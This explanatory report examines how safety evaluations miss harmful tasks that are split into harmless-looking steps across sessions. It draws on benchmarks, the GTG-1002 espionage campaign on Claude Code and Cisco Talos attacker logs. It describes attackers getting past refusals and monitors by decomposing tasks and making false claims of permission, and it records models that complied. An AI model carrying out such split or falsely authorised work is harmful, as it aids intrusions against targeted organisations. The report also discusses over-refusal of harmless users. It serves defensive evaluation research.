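# Evaluating AI safety by session, by task or by sequence when a sensitive task is split up

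## Sessions, tasks and sequences as units of safety evaluation

Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations partly to find out whether people could use an AI model to cause harm. In the usual test for misuse, the evaluator sends the model harmful requests one at a time and counts how many it declines. A high count is good evidence that the model declines individual harmful requests, but a person may need many requests to reach a harmful goal. If the goal can be divided into parts that each look acceptable alone, the person can send the parts separately and combine the answers. Researchers call this decomposition. David Glukhov, Erik Jones and their co-authors described the problem in papers from 2023 and 2024, and the attackers behind a 2025 espionage campaign spread their work over many interactions with Anthropic's coding agent in much the same way.

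In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents, meaning language models that run in a loop and operate tools such as databases and file stores. They gave each task to seven agents both whole and as a series of steps, clearing the conversation between steps. Six of the seven refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks, so an evaluator who tested only whole tasks would have reported that they were well guarded. When given the steps, the same six refused in only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of tasks and fully completed 42.7 to 68.3 percent.

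### What an evaluator sees at each level

A request is one message that asks the model for something. A session is one continuous exchange, after which the model starts again without the earlier messages. A task is the whole goal a user pursues, whether in one session or several. A sequence is an ordered series of interactions, within a session or across sessions, that an evaluator judges together. A user history is everything one person has sent and received. Providers can only approximate it, because they observe accounts rather than people. Linkage is how well they can tell that several sessions or accounts serve the same person or group.

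Suppose a prohibited task T needs three parts, A, B and C, and no part is enough by itself. A user gets A in one session on Monday, B in another on Thursday, and C the following week through a second account, with forty ordinary requests in between.

| Unit | What the evaluator has to look at | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Request | B | B is acceptable |
| Session | B and some follow-up questions | Still acceptable, since nothing mentions A or C |
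| Sequence (the first account's sessions) | A, B and ordinary requests | Grounds for suspicion, perhaps |
| User history | A, B, C and all forty ordinary requests | Every part is there for anyone who can pick it out |
| Task | T and the combined answers | The user has T |

The last row differs from the others because scoring it requires knowing T. The evaluator wrote T and can therefore check at the end whether the answers together accomplish it. A provider watching live traffic has no list of goals to check against, only requests, accounts and whatever it can infer from them.

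### Why the parts are hard to refuse

AI services usually have two layers of defence against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that break its rules. A monitor is a separate system that checks the model's traffic and flags or blocks suspected misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical service with both. One classifier checks every request before the model receives it, and another checks the request and the answer together. The service suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and identity checks make it harder for them to return under a new name.

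A stateless safeguard judges only the current input, while a stateful one also uses earlier interactions. The distinction is relative, since a classifier that reads the whole conversation is stateful within a session but stateless across sessions. The ban in Clymer and colleagues' example is slightly stateful because it depends on a count of earlier flags. But the count includes only requests that looked suspicious on their own, so A, B and C would not add to it.

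Classifying single requests more accurately does not solve this, because harmless users ask for the same things. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built 91 harmful tasks that together need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, then collected 11,393 harmless requests for those pieces, about 31 for each. A safeguard that refuses requests for a piece also refuses the harmless users who need it. The attacker differs from these users in what they do with the answer, which the request does not show.

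In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) split questions that models refuse, and comparable questions that models answer, into smaller queries. They then tested whether the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 could tell the two sets of queries apart by their text. It scored an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Training the classifier on examples of this specific attack raised its AUC to 0.76. Kothamasu and colleagues likewise found that three guard models labelled about 97 percent of the separate steps in their study benign.

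The parts look harmless partly by design. Kothamasu and colleagues instructed a language model to produce steps that look harmless, and Sun and colleagues included a task in their set only if every part would pass a stateless check. Neither figure therefore measures the share of real harmful goals that can be split into such parts. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the parts often still show some sign of the harmful goal. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the original questions and 48.3 percent of the smaller queries, so it still declined or failed to answer about half of the smaller ones.

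### Three situations that look alike

Writers use "multi-turn" and "multi-step" loosely, and the words cover situations in which the evidence of harm sits in quite different places.

In gradual escalation, a user moves step by step towards a harmful request within one session, building each message on the last answer, so all the evidence is in one transcript. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes detectors trained on 98,626 conversations, and its dataset separates escalation (4,986 conversations) from task decomposition (2,095). A conversation is labelled an attack if any one of the model's answers contains harmful content, so the detector reads the whole session but harm is defined by individual replies. A conversation in which each reply was harmless would count as safe, even if the replies together added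 up to something harmful.

When the parts of a task go to sessions with no shared memory, no single transcript contains the whole task. Isak and Dressman (2026) write in *Magnet* that "the agent is stateless between conversations, but the attacker is not." Only the user has all the parts in one place, so a provider that wants to see them together has to reassemble them from its own records. To isolate the effect of delivery, Isak and Dressman keep the parts of a task fixed and change only whether they are sent all in one message, one after another in a single session, or each in a fresh session.

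The parts can also leave their effects in a shared workspace. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) gives coding agents three routine work orders in succession on one code repository. Each change passes for ordinary engineering, but together the three open a security hole that puts whoever later relies on the code at risk. Nobody has to combine separate answers, because the changes accumulate in the repository, where its owner can inspect the result. The unit of evaluation is therefore three work orders, one finished codebase and one automated exploit that either works against the running program or fails. By default, the agent starts each work order in a new session and finds only the code from the earlier ones. In a variant, it also keeps the conversation.

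Real tests mix these situations. Kothamasu and colleagues clear the conversation between steps, as though different accounts had sent them, but keep the altered files and databases. The sessions are separate but share a workspace, so a defender can inspect changes that would not be there if the user had taken every answer elsewhere.

### What the rates measure

Refusal rate is the share of test items on which the model declines, so it depends on what counts as an item. Kothamasu and colleagues record a refusal for a task if the agent declines the whole task or any one of its steps. Their tasks averaged six steps. If refusals were independent, an agent that declined 3 percent of steps would show a refusal on about 17 percent of six-step tasks (1 − 0.97⁶), and one that declined 1 percent would show a refusal on about 6 percent. So the 5.5 to 16.6 percent in their results corresponds to roughly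 1 to 3 percent of individual requests. A study that counted requests would report this lower rate for the same behaviour.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test tasks completed to the standard the study sets. Kothamasu and colleagues require a task to pass every checkpoint, most of which are automatic inspections of the files and databases afterwards. Isak and Dressman require half the points on a scoring rubric, and Steinberg and Gal require a working exploit. In their main measure, Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker has received an answer to every necessary part, whether or not the answers have been combined.

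Even judgements of single replies are unreliable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and found that 23 did not define harmfulness. They then applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent depending on the evaluator and model, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2 percent for one model and 5.0 percent for the other. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale cut the overall rate from 4.6 to 1.3 percent. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point, but the spread between evaluators does not depend on them.

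Testing whole tasks involves that same uncertainty and requires further choices. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that multi-turn studies report the maximum number of turns, whether conversation state resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful response or a completed harmful task. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. This depends on the criteria for success, the range of goals, the attack conditions and how a study combines repeated attempts. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing a success rate per request with a success rate per task has the same flaw.

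Monitors need different measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision depends heavily on how common misuse is. If a monitor has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, about 99 percent of its flags are right on a test set that is half harmful, but fewer than 1 percent of its flags are right when one user in 10,000 is a misuser. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1, which combines precision and recall, and reports recall with the false-positive rate held below 10 percent. That limit is generous for a live service. Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to block at most 1 percent of the harmless requests that resemble attack parts and 0.5 percent of other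 traffic.

The unit of evaluation also affects the false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, with independent errors, will flag about 63 percent of harmless users at least once if each sends a hundred requests.

### Testing the model, the monitoring or the service

An evaluation may test the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring, or both together. Kothamasu and colleagues measure what agents refuse and what they complete, and leave new defences to later work. Pramod and colleagues run monitors over finished transcripts and leave the model's safety training out of the evaluation. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* allows red teaming of all safeguards combined or of individual components. It counts barriers to access and maintaining defences over time as safeguards.

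The natural unit for evaluating a model's refusals is whatever the model has in its context, which means a request or a session. A model that starts Thursday's session with no record of Monday's cannot connect B to A, and it would be odd to count that as poor judgement. Scoring the same model by task is still worthwhile, but it measures how much protection refusals give when there are no other safeguards.

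A monitor can keep records that the model lacks, so an evaluator should score the monitor over the span those records cover. Isak and Dressman tested a detector over too short a span, judging each session separately, on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. Its flags were nearly always right (96.2 percent precision), but it missed more than half of the attacks (44.6 percent recall).

A test of the whole service has to combine safeguards that act on different units. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, hired attackers try to get past the refusals and classifiers together, while the developer only simulates account bans. It tells the attackers when a ban would have occurred and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The result is a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent, which a further model converts into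 the risk that novices complete a harmful project. The attackers may send any input, so they can split up a request, but the curve still counts requests, and moving from those counts to finished tasks depends on the risk model.

Task completion alone would not be enough for such a test. Sun and colleagues point out that a policy can lower attack success merely by blocking attackers and harmless users at the same rate. Their tasks need four parts on average. A filter that blocked a random fifth of all requests would let a four-part task through only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴) if the attacker never retried, even though it could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The evaluator therefore has to both score attacks by task and count the harmless requests that the service refused.

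## Real misuse campaigns spread over many sessions

Investigators of real misuse have to piece a campaign together from whatever records they can get. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its own service records to trace an espionage campaign in 2025. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, used logs from attackers' own machines in 2026.

### The espionage campaign on Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source on the campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed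 a handful of successful break-ins.

The attackers had built software to run the campaign. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude. Anthropic writes that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also falsely claimed to work for security firms doing defensive testing. A typical session would therefore have looked like part of a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

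It is less clear how harmless the sessions would have looked without that cover story. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours on a database operation that included copying account details, creating a backdoor and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. An honest tester has little reason to sort data that way, so someone who read the whole operation might well have become suspicious without knowing about any other target. Claude also kept notes on each attack so that work could resume days later. A session that started from those notes would have had much more context than a single step sent to a model with no memory.

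Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress more detail under oath that December. His written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), described a network of "many accounts" whose separate instances of Claude worked on parts of attacks against different targets. Graham said the parts often seemed benign and formed a malicious pattern only when combined.

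Some facts about the campaign were visible only across many sessions. A single session could show activity on one network, but not that the same people were attacking about 30 organisations, or how fast they were working. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) The timing of activity across the whole campaign was also part of the evidence for Chinese sponsorship, because the operators kept office hours, stopped for lunch and observed Chinese national holidays.

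Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of accounts, sessions or operators. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It also estimates that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

### How Anthropic noticed the campaign

According to the report, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Graham told Congress that within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, one of Anthropic's automated systems set off an immediate human investigation. Those systems include cyber misuse classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns security teams write to recognise known malicious material.

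It is unclear from either account whether a single request or activity that built up over time triggered the alarm. The campaign's length may have mattered only because it gave a stateless detector, which judges each request separately, many chances to flag one. If such a detector flags only one in every 1,000 of an attacker's requests, and the flags are independent, it has about a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one request in 3,000 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

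In the investigation that followed, staff did look across sessions. Over ten days, they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Counting both periods, up to about three and a half weeks passed between the first confirmed offensive activity and a full picture of the campaign. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness in a target, exploit it and explore the target from inside, so the attackers had time for many such jobs.

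Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers and shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers. It also began working on detecting autonomous attacks early and on new ways to investigate large distributed operations.

A later comparison suggests that a monitor counting the kinds of suspicious activity in each user's history would have placed GTG-1002 alongside dozens of less dangerous users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users had used more. The group differed from them in how its software chained the techniques into a complete operation.

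### What outside researchers questioned

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack on their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately.

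Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported harsher reactions. A security specialist who goes by djnn complained that outsiders could verify little of the report. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

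Most of these objections concern how autonomous or novel the attacks were, not the claim about splitting. If Beaumont is right that the tools were ordinary, single sessions would have been even harder to tell from honest security work. Easterly's wish for prompts and code samples is relevant to splitting, however, because without transcripts outsiders cannot judge how harmless a session looked or try a different monitor on it. The attackers also combined splitting with a false claim of permission, and the report does not separate the effects of the two.

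### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Cisco Talos did have transcripts from other attackers. AI coding tools keep logs of prompts on the user's machine, and Talos collected logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos calls the collection "significant" but gives no total for sessions, machines or attackers. It gives session counts for three operations, which add up to 71. For some others, it recovered instruction files, tools and output but no conversations. The table lists the cases in which Talos describes a task being split up or an unverified claim of permission.

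| Case | Records that Talos describes | Claim of permission | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail operation | 5 sessions | The recipients were the operator's own users | Not described |
| Website penetration testing | 64 sessions, over 500 shell actions | The operator owned the site or server | Not described |
| Access to paid AI and video services | 2 sessions, over 4,200 tool actions | The work was part of a hacking competition | Not described |
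| Denial-of-service tool | Conversation, sessions not counted | The equipment belonged to the operator | Not described |
| Cryptocurrency scam chatbot | Saved instructions and project files | All targets had prior approval | Not described |
| Novice vulnerability hunting | Conversations, sessions not counted | A company had invited the search | Not described |
| Hephaestus toolkit | Agent definitions and playbooks | Not described | Over a dozen agents, 15 playbooks |

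#### Task splitting

Six of these cases involve claims of permission, and one involves splitting up a task. Talos reports more generally that attackers got past safeguards by spreading risky actions over several sessions and files, and Axios adds that some opened new sessions midway through a task. Neither says how many attackers did so.

Hephaestus, the one detailed example, ran break-in campaigns over several months without human involvement. Each of its playbooks covered one stage, and no agent had the full objective. Talos concluded that the operators had carried out a series of break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found "little to no evidence" that a model had pushed back.

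That lack of resistance is weaker evidence than it seems that splitting the work reduced refusals. Elsewhere in the same collection, models helped with openly offensive work after the user briefly claimed to have permission, so Hephaestus might have met few refusals even if its operators had asked for more at once. The operators also worded their instructions to avoid refusals, which could explain some of the compliance. Separating these effects requires a controlled comparison, such as the one by Kothamasu and colleagues, who gave agents the same tasks whole and in steps.

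#### False claims of permission

When a user falsely claims permission, the harmful request is still visible, but the model has no proof that the user is entitled to make it. In the 64-session operation, a model asked for written authorisation before it would run one exploit against a live website. In other conversations, only a remark such as "my own server" preceded password attacks. Some evidence suggests that this operator was a legitimate consultant, so some of the claims of permission in the logs may be true.

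The wider record sometimes contradicted what a user had said. The same operator acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target but later tested passwords against it. In the bulk-mail case, the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" but withdrew its objection when the operator said the recipients were former users. Elsewhere, the operator had described the mailing lists as separate third-party audiences. A monitor with access to the earlier material could have checked the claim against it, so reviewing more of the record can help even when nobody has split the task.

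The denial-of-service case shows how a simple score can be wrong about a single session. The model built a basic tool for flooding a target with traffic, and it began to object repeatedly only later, as the intended use became clearer. The operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. An evaluator who counted any refusal as a success would have passed this session, even though the operator got a working tool.

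Logs from a user's machine can also show what happened after a refusal. One Spanish-speaking operator gave up on a model that kept refusing and did the work with an uncensored one. The first model's provider would have seen refusals and no completed task. Anthropic has the same limitation because it can see only what people do with Claude. Talos sees activity across several companies' products, but only on the machines whose logs it has found.

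Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, put splitting in the headline, but Talos documents claims of permission in far more cases than splitting. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* also describes an attacker who claimed permission. It reports that OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server, in which the attacker had presented work on real break-ins as authorised testing. Because these sessions come from one attacker, they add little to an estimate of how many attackers behave this way.

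### How common split misuse is

The GTG-1002 and Hephaestus cases are good evidence that attackers split up harmful work, and Anthropic has since found something similar outside hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers. The individual requests, such as price enquiries and supplier searches, seemed mundane, but briefings to the user's director openly described the arrangement as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

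This evidence does not show how common split campaigns are. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The 832 accounts are not a random sample either, because Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of banned accounts for having records detailed enough to classify. Even within that set, the published figures do not give the share of split campaigns. The MITRE catalogue has codes for individual techniques but none for software that chains them together.

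Known cases of misuse exclude campaigns that nobody noticed, and splitting may be one reason they went unnoticed. Suppose a provider catches half of the misusers who ask for things outright and a tenth of those who split their tasks. If 10 percent of the misusers it catches are splitters, then splitters make up about 36 percent of all misusers. If it caught both kinds at the same rate, they would make up 10 percent. The caught cases look the same in both situations, so the provider cannot tell them apart unless it knows how often it misses each kind of misuse.

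Talos's collection has a different bias because it covers only attackers who left their logs exposed. Such careless people may also make less effort to hide their aims from a model, which would make splitting look rarer than it is. Anthropic's choice of unusual cases could make splitting look more common, while the difficulty of detecting split campaigns makes it look rarer. Combining the collections would not cancel these errors, because nobody knows how large they are.

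Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of their year, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A provider that gets better at connecting sessions will also report more split campaigns, even if attackers behave as before.

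Providers could narrow the uncertainty by measuring what they miss. They could have testers run known split campaigns on the live service without warning the monitoring team, then count how many the team finds. They could also compare their own records with independently collected ones. If Talos's logs contained 40 misusers' accounts on one service and the provider had already banned ten of them, it could estimate its detection rate at roughly 25 percent. That estimate would probably be too high, since attackers careless enough to expose their logs are likely also easier to catch.

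## The same harmful tasks tested whole and in separate steps

The comparison by Kothamasu and colleagues shows what a model does when asked for the whole job at once, which records of real campaigns do not show. It uses a set of test tasks called DecompBench, which they built at Carnegie Mellon University, released in June 2026 and revised in October. The benchmark measures how often malicious actors succeed in getting chatbots to break their rules, and developers can use the measurements to see where their safeguards fail. Williams (2026), in *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, goes too far in writing that it prevents malicious actors from succeeding.

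### Tasks, steps and checkpoints

The 253 tasks involve simulated workplace services, such as a database, a code-hosting site and a file store, and fall into eight categories. Audit tampering (24.5 percent) and financial crime (22.1 percent) make up almost half, and the other six account for between 5.9 and 13 percent each.

Kothamasu and colleagues required the tasks to meet four criteria, so that each could be split in a realistic and valid way. Two of these matter most for comparing whole tasks with steps. First, each step must look harmless on its own, because otherwise an agent could refuse the split task just because one step revealed its purpose. Second, the whole task must be hard to carry out, because a misuser would have little reason to trick a well-guarded model if a weak one without safeguards could do it. A language model also rated the feasibility and realism of each proposed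 scenario from 1 to 5, and the team discarded any that scored below 3 on either.

The guard models flagged between 41 and 53 of the 1,522 steps as harmful, depending on the guard. If each flagged step belonged to a different task, up to a fifth of the tasks would contain one. Some split tasks may therefore have been refused because a step looked suspicious by itself.

Between steps, the researchers clear the conversation but keep the workspace, so the results of earlier steps can reach later ones only through files and database entries. Before the next task, they restore the workspace to its original state. Tasks have three to nine steps, with an average of six.

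The evaluator scores each attempt against a list of checkpoints, about four per task. Each checkpoint is a change that a successful attack must produce, such as a particular row in a database or an uploaded file. An attempt counts as a capability failure if it misses at least one checkpoint and includes no refusal of the whole task or of any step.

Fixed rules score three quarters of the checkpoints. A language model, GPT-4o, at least partly judges the rest, such as whether a forged document is plausible. One of the researchers checked 150 of these judgements and agreed with 91 percent. At that rate, GPT-4o would get about 22 checkpoints wrong per run of the benchmark. These errors would inflate the success rate by at most about nine percentage points, if each fell in a different task and turned a failure into a success.

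### Results for seven agents

The first four columns of figures come from Kothamasu and colleagues. The last is an estimate for single steps, explained below.

| Agent | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed | Implied refusals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 1.1% |
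| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 2.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 0.3% |

Refusals fell for every agent in all eight categories. They fell least for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, because it refused few tasks to begin with. None of the other six agents completed more than 2.8 percent of the tasks when given them whole.

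GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B ran the benchmark three times, and the other four agents ran it once. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate on split tasks averaged 6.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. Chance could therefore easily explain why GPT-5.6-sol refused slightly more split tasks than Claude Opus 5, but it could not plausibly explain a fall in refusal rate from around 90 percent to 17 percent or less.

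The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than the same companies' smaller models. Refusals explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 refused about 8 percentage points more of the split tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5 but completed 25 points fewer. After reading transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the difference to overthinking, though they did not test that explanation separately.

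A task counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, so the success rate leaves out much partial progress. GPT-5-mini passed 87.4 percent of all checkpoints on split tasks. If tasks have similar numbers of checkpoints, it passed about 60 percent of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed. Someone misusing the model might be able to finish some of those tasks by hand.

Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks. Those nine would contain only about 37 checkpoints, yet the model passed roughly 140, so most of the passes must have come from tasks that count as refused. Perhaps the agent did part of the work before it declined, or perhaps some checkpoints pass even when an agent does nothing. An evaluator who reported only the refusal rate would miss this discrepancy and have no reason to investigate it.

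### From refusals per task to refusals per step

The last column of the table gives the implied refusal rate per step, q, assuming that an agent refuses each step with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses at least one of n steps is then R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so q = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). GPT-5.6-sol refused 16.6 percent of split tasks, so with six steps the implied rate is 1 − 0.834^(1/6), or about 3.0 percent.

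A whole task is a single request, so its refusal rate is already a rate per request. The six agents that declined most whole tasks refused 88.3–96.4 percent of them, but refused roughly 0.9–3.0 percent of requests when the tasks were split into steps. This gap is larger than the one between the published rates.

Refusals are probably not independent, since some tasks are likely to have several suspicious steps and others none. Without assuming independence, the share of steps refused must lie between 2.8 percent, if GPT-5.6-sol refused exactly one step in every task counted as refused (16.6 divided by 6), and 16.6 percent, if it refused all six. The estimate of 3.0 percent is close to the lower limit, so clustering would mean that the agent refused a larger share of steps than the table suggests.

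Researchers often make the same assumption about success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula pᵗ, which gives the chance that a model completes all t steps if it completes each with probability p and never corrects a mistake. By that formula, the success rates of 42.7 to 68.3 percent would mean that agents got about 87 to 94 percent of steps right. But the formula can be far off. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on ordinary software jobs, singly and in chains of up to 20. The models passed 20-job chains 33 percentage points more often than their pass rates on the single jobs would predict. The jobs in a chain depended only loosely on one another, so agents could sometimes take shortcuts, which may explain part of the gap. An evaluator who wants a success rate per step would do better to record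 each step than to work backwards from the success rate for the whole task.

If refusals were the only protection against split tasks, an agent would have to refuse about 32 percent of steps to refuse at least one step in 90 percent of six-step tasks (1 − 0.1^(1/6)). Harmless users make similar requests. If the agent could not tell the difference, someone who made six of them for a legitimate project would also have a 90 percent chance of at least one refusal.

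DecompBench contains no harmless tasks, so its refusal rates cannot distinguish an agent that refuses only harmful tasks from one that refuses harmless ones too. In an extreme case of such over-refusal, Wan, Nourian and colleagues tested a model on harmless tasks and one provider's safety filter blocked 87.8 percent of its runs. The model passed 90.9 percent of the runs that the filter allowed.

### Why the remaining split tasks failed

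When the six more cautious agents failed a whole task, they had usually refused it, but their failures on split tasks were mostly capability failures. Across all seven agents, refusals account for 2.8 to 32.1 percent of the split tasks that fell short of full success, and capability failures account for the rest.

Kothamasu and colleagues sorted the capability failures into eight causes. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example with a malformed command. In other cases, the agent could not find the right table, produced a document with wrong values, ran out of time or misunderstood the goal. No single cause accounts for more than 30 percent of any agent's capability failures.

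Some failures came from the handover between steps. In one task, each step had to obtain information that the next step needed. The agent misread a reply and saved the wrong value, so everything after that went wrong, but it still reported success at every step. The evaluator inspected the workspace at the end, found none of the required changes and scored the attempt as a failure. Someone who scored each step by the agent's own report would have recorded a success.

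GPT-5-mini had 198 capability failures over its three runs. In 57 percent of them, the first mistake came in the final third of the steps, by which point the agent had often done a good part of the work.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) spread harmful tasks over several messages in one conversation. Technical errors accounted for 74 percent of the attempts that their agents neither refused nor completed. Isak and Dressman found that refusals made up the largest share of failed attempts when all the parts of a task came at once, a smaller share when the same parts came in successive messages, and the smallest share when each part had its own session.

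A model's inability to complete a harmful task gives little lasting protection. Of 253 split tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 108, refused 37 and failed 108 in other ways. A later model that refused the same 37 but made no mistakes would complete 216, or 85 percent. Its refusal rate would be unchanged, so a safety evaluation that reported only refusals would give the same result for both models.

These figures distinguish refusal from inability less reliably than they appear to. Kothamasu and colleagues count a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines, and Isak and Dressman classify anything short of a clear refusal as a loss of context. If an agent left out the harmful part of a job without saying so, both studies would record it as unable to finish.

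### Easier steps as well as less suspicious ones

Splitting a task hides its purpose, but it also means that someone has already worked out a plan and the agent only has to carry out one small piece at a time. The success rate could therefore rise even for an agent that never refuses anything.

Kothamasu and colleagues ran a control with a weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that a developer had modified not to refuse. Given only the whole tasks, it refused none of the 253 and completed none, passing 5.9 percent of the checkpoints. This is evidence that the tasks are hard, as required, since a model that is merely willing cannot do them. It does not show how much the plan helps, because the weak model never received the separate steps. If it had completed many tasks when given the steps, a misuser with a good plan would hardly need the guarded models.

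Qwen3-Coder-30B refused relatively few whole tasks, so its results give a rough idea of how much of the improvement from splitting comes from fewer refusals. It completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks it did not refuse. If the refused tasks were no harder than the others, removing refusals alone should have raised its success rate from 15.7 to about 20 percent, but the rate rose to 32 percent. On that assumption, fewer refusals explain roughly 4 or 5 of the 16 percentage points, and something else explains the remaining 12.

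The results for the stronger agents also suggest that the whole tasks were harder. Five agents completed none of them, although together they made about 205 attempts without refusing. GPT-5-mini made 89 of those attempts, yet it completed 72 percent of the split tasks it did not refuse. The agents may have struggled without a plan, or they may have withheld part of the work without saying so.

The fall in refusals is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than the rise in success. Testing a strong agent without safeguards on both versions of each task would help separate the two effects. Brown and colleagues take a different approach to this problem, also splitting comparable questions that models answer willingly.

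Clearing the conversation may affect performance too. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more of them, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Clearing the conversation in DecompBench could spare some agents that problem, but it could also deprive them of information, as with the misread reply. Kothamasu and colleagues clear the conversation in every split run, so their results do not show which effect is larger, or how many refusals would return if the agent could see its earlier steps.

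### How far the gap depends on the test set

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on tasks from two earlier benchmarks. The first, *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), likewise uses simulated workplace services. They picked 99 of its tasks in which the user has a malicious aim. The agents refused only 11.1 to 29.3 percent of these, even though the tasks were not split up. The second, by Li and colleagues, has 365 tasks, each written both as a single request and as a series of messages.

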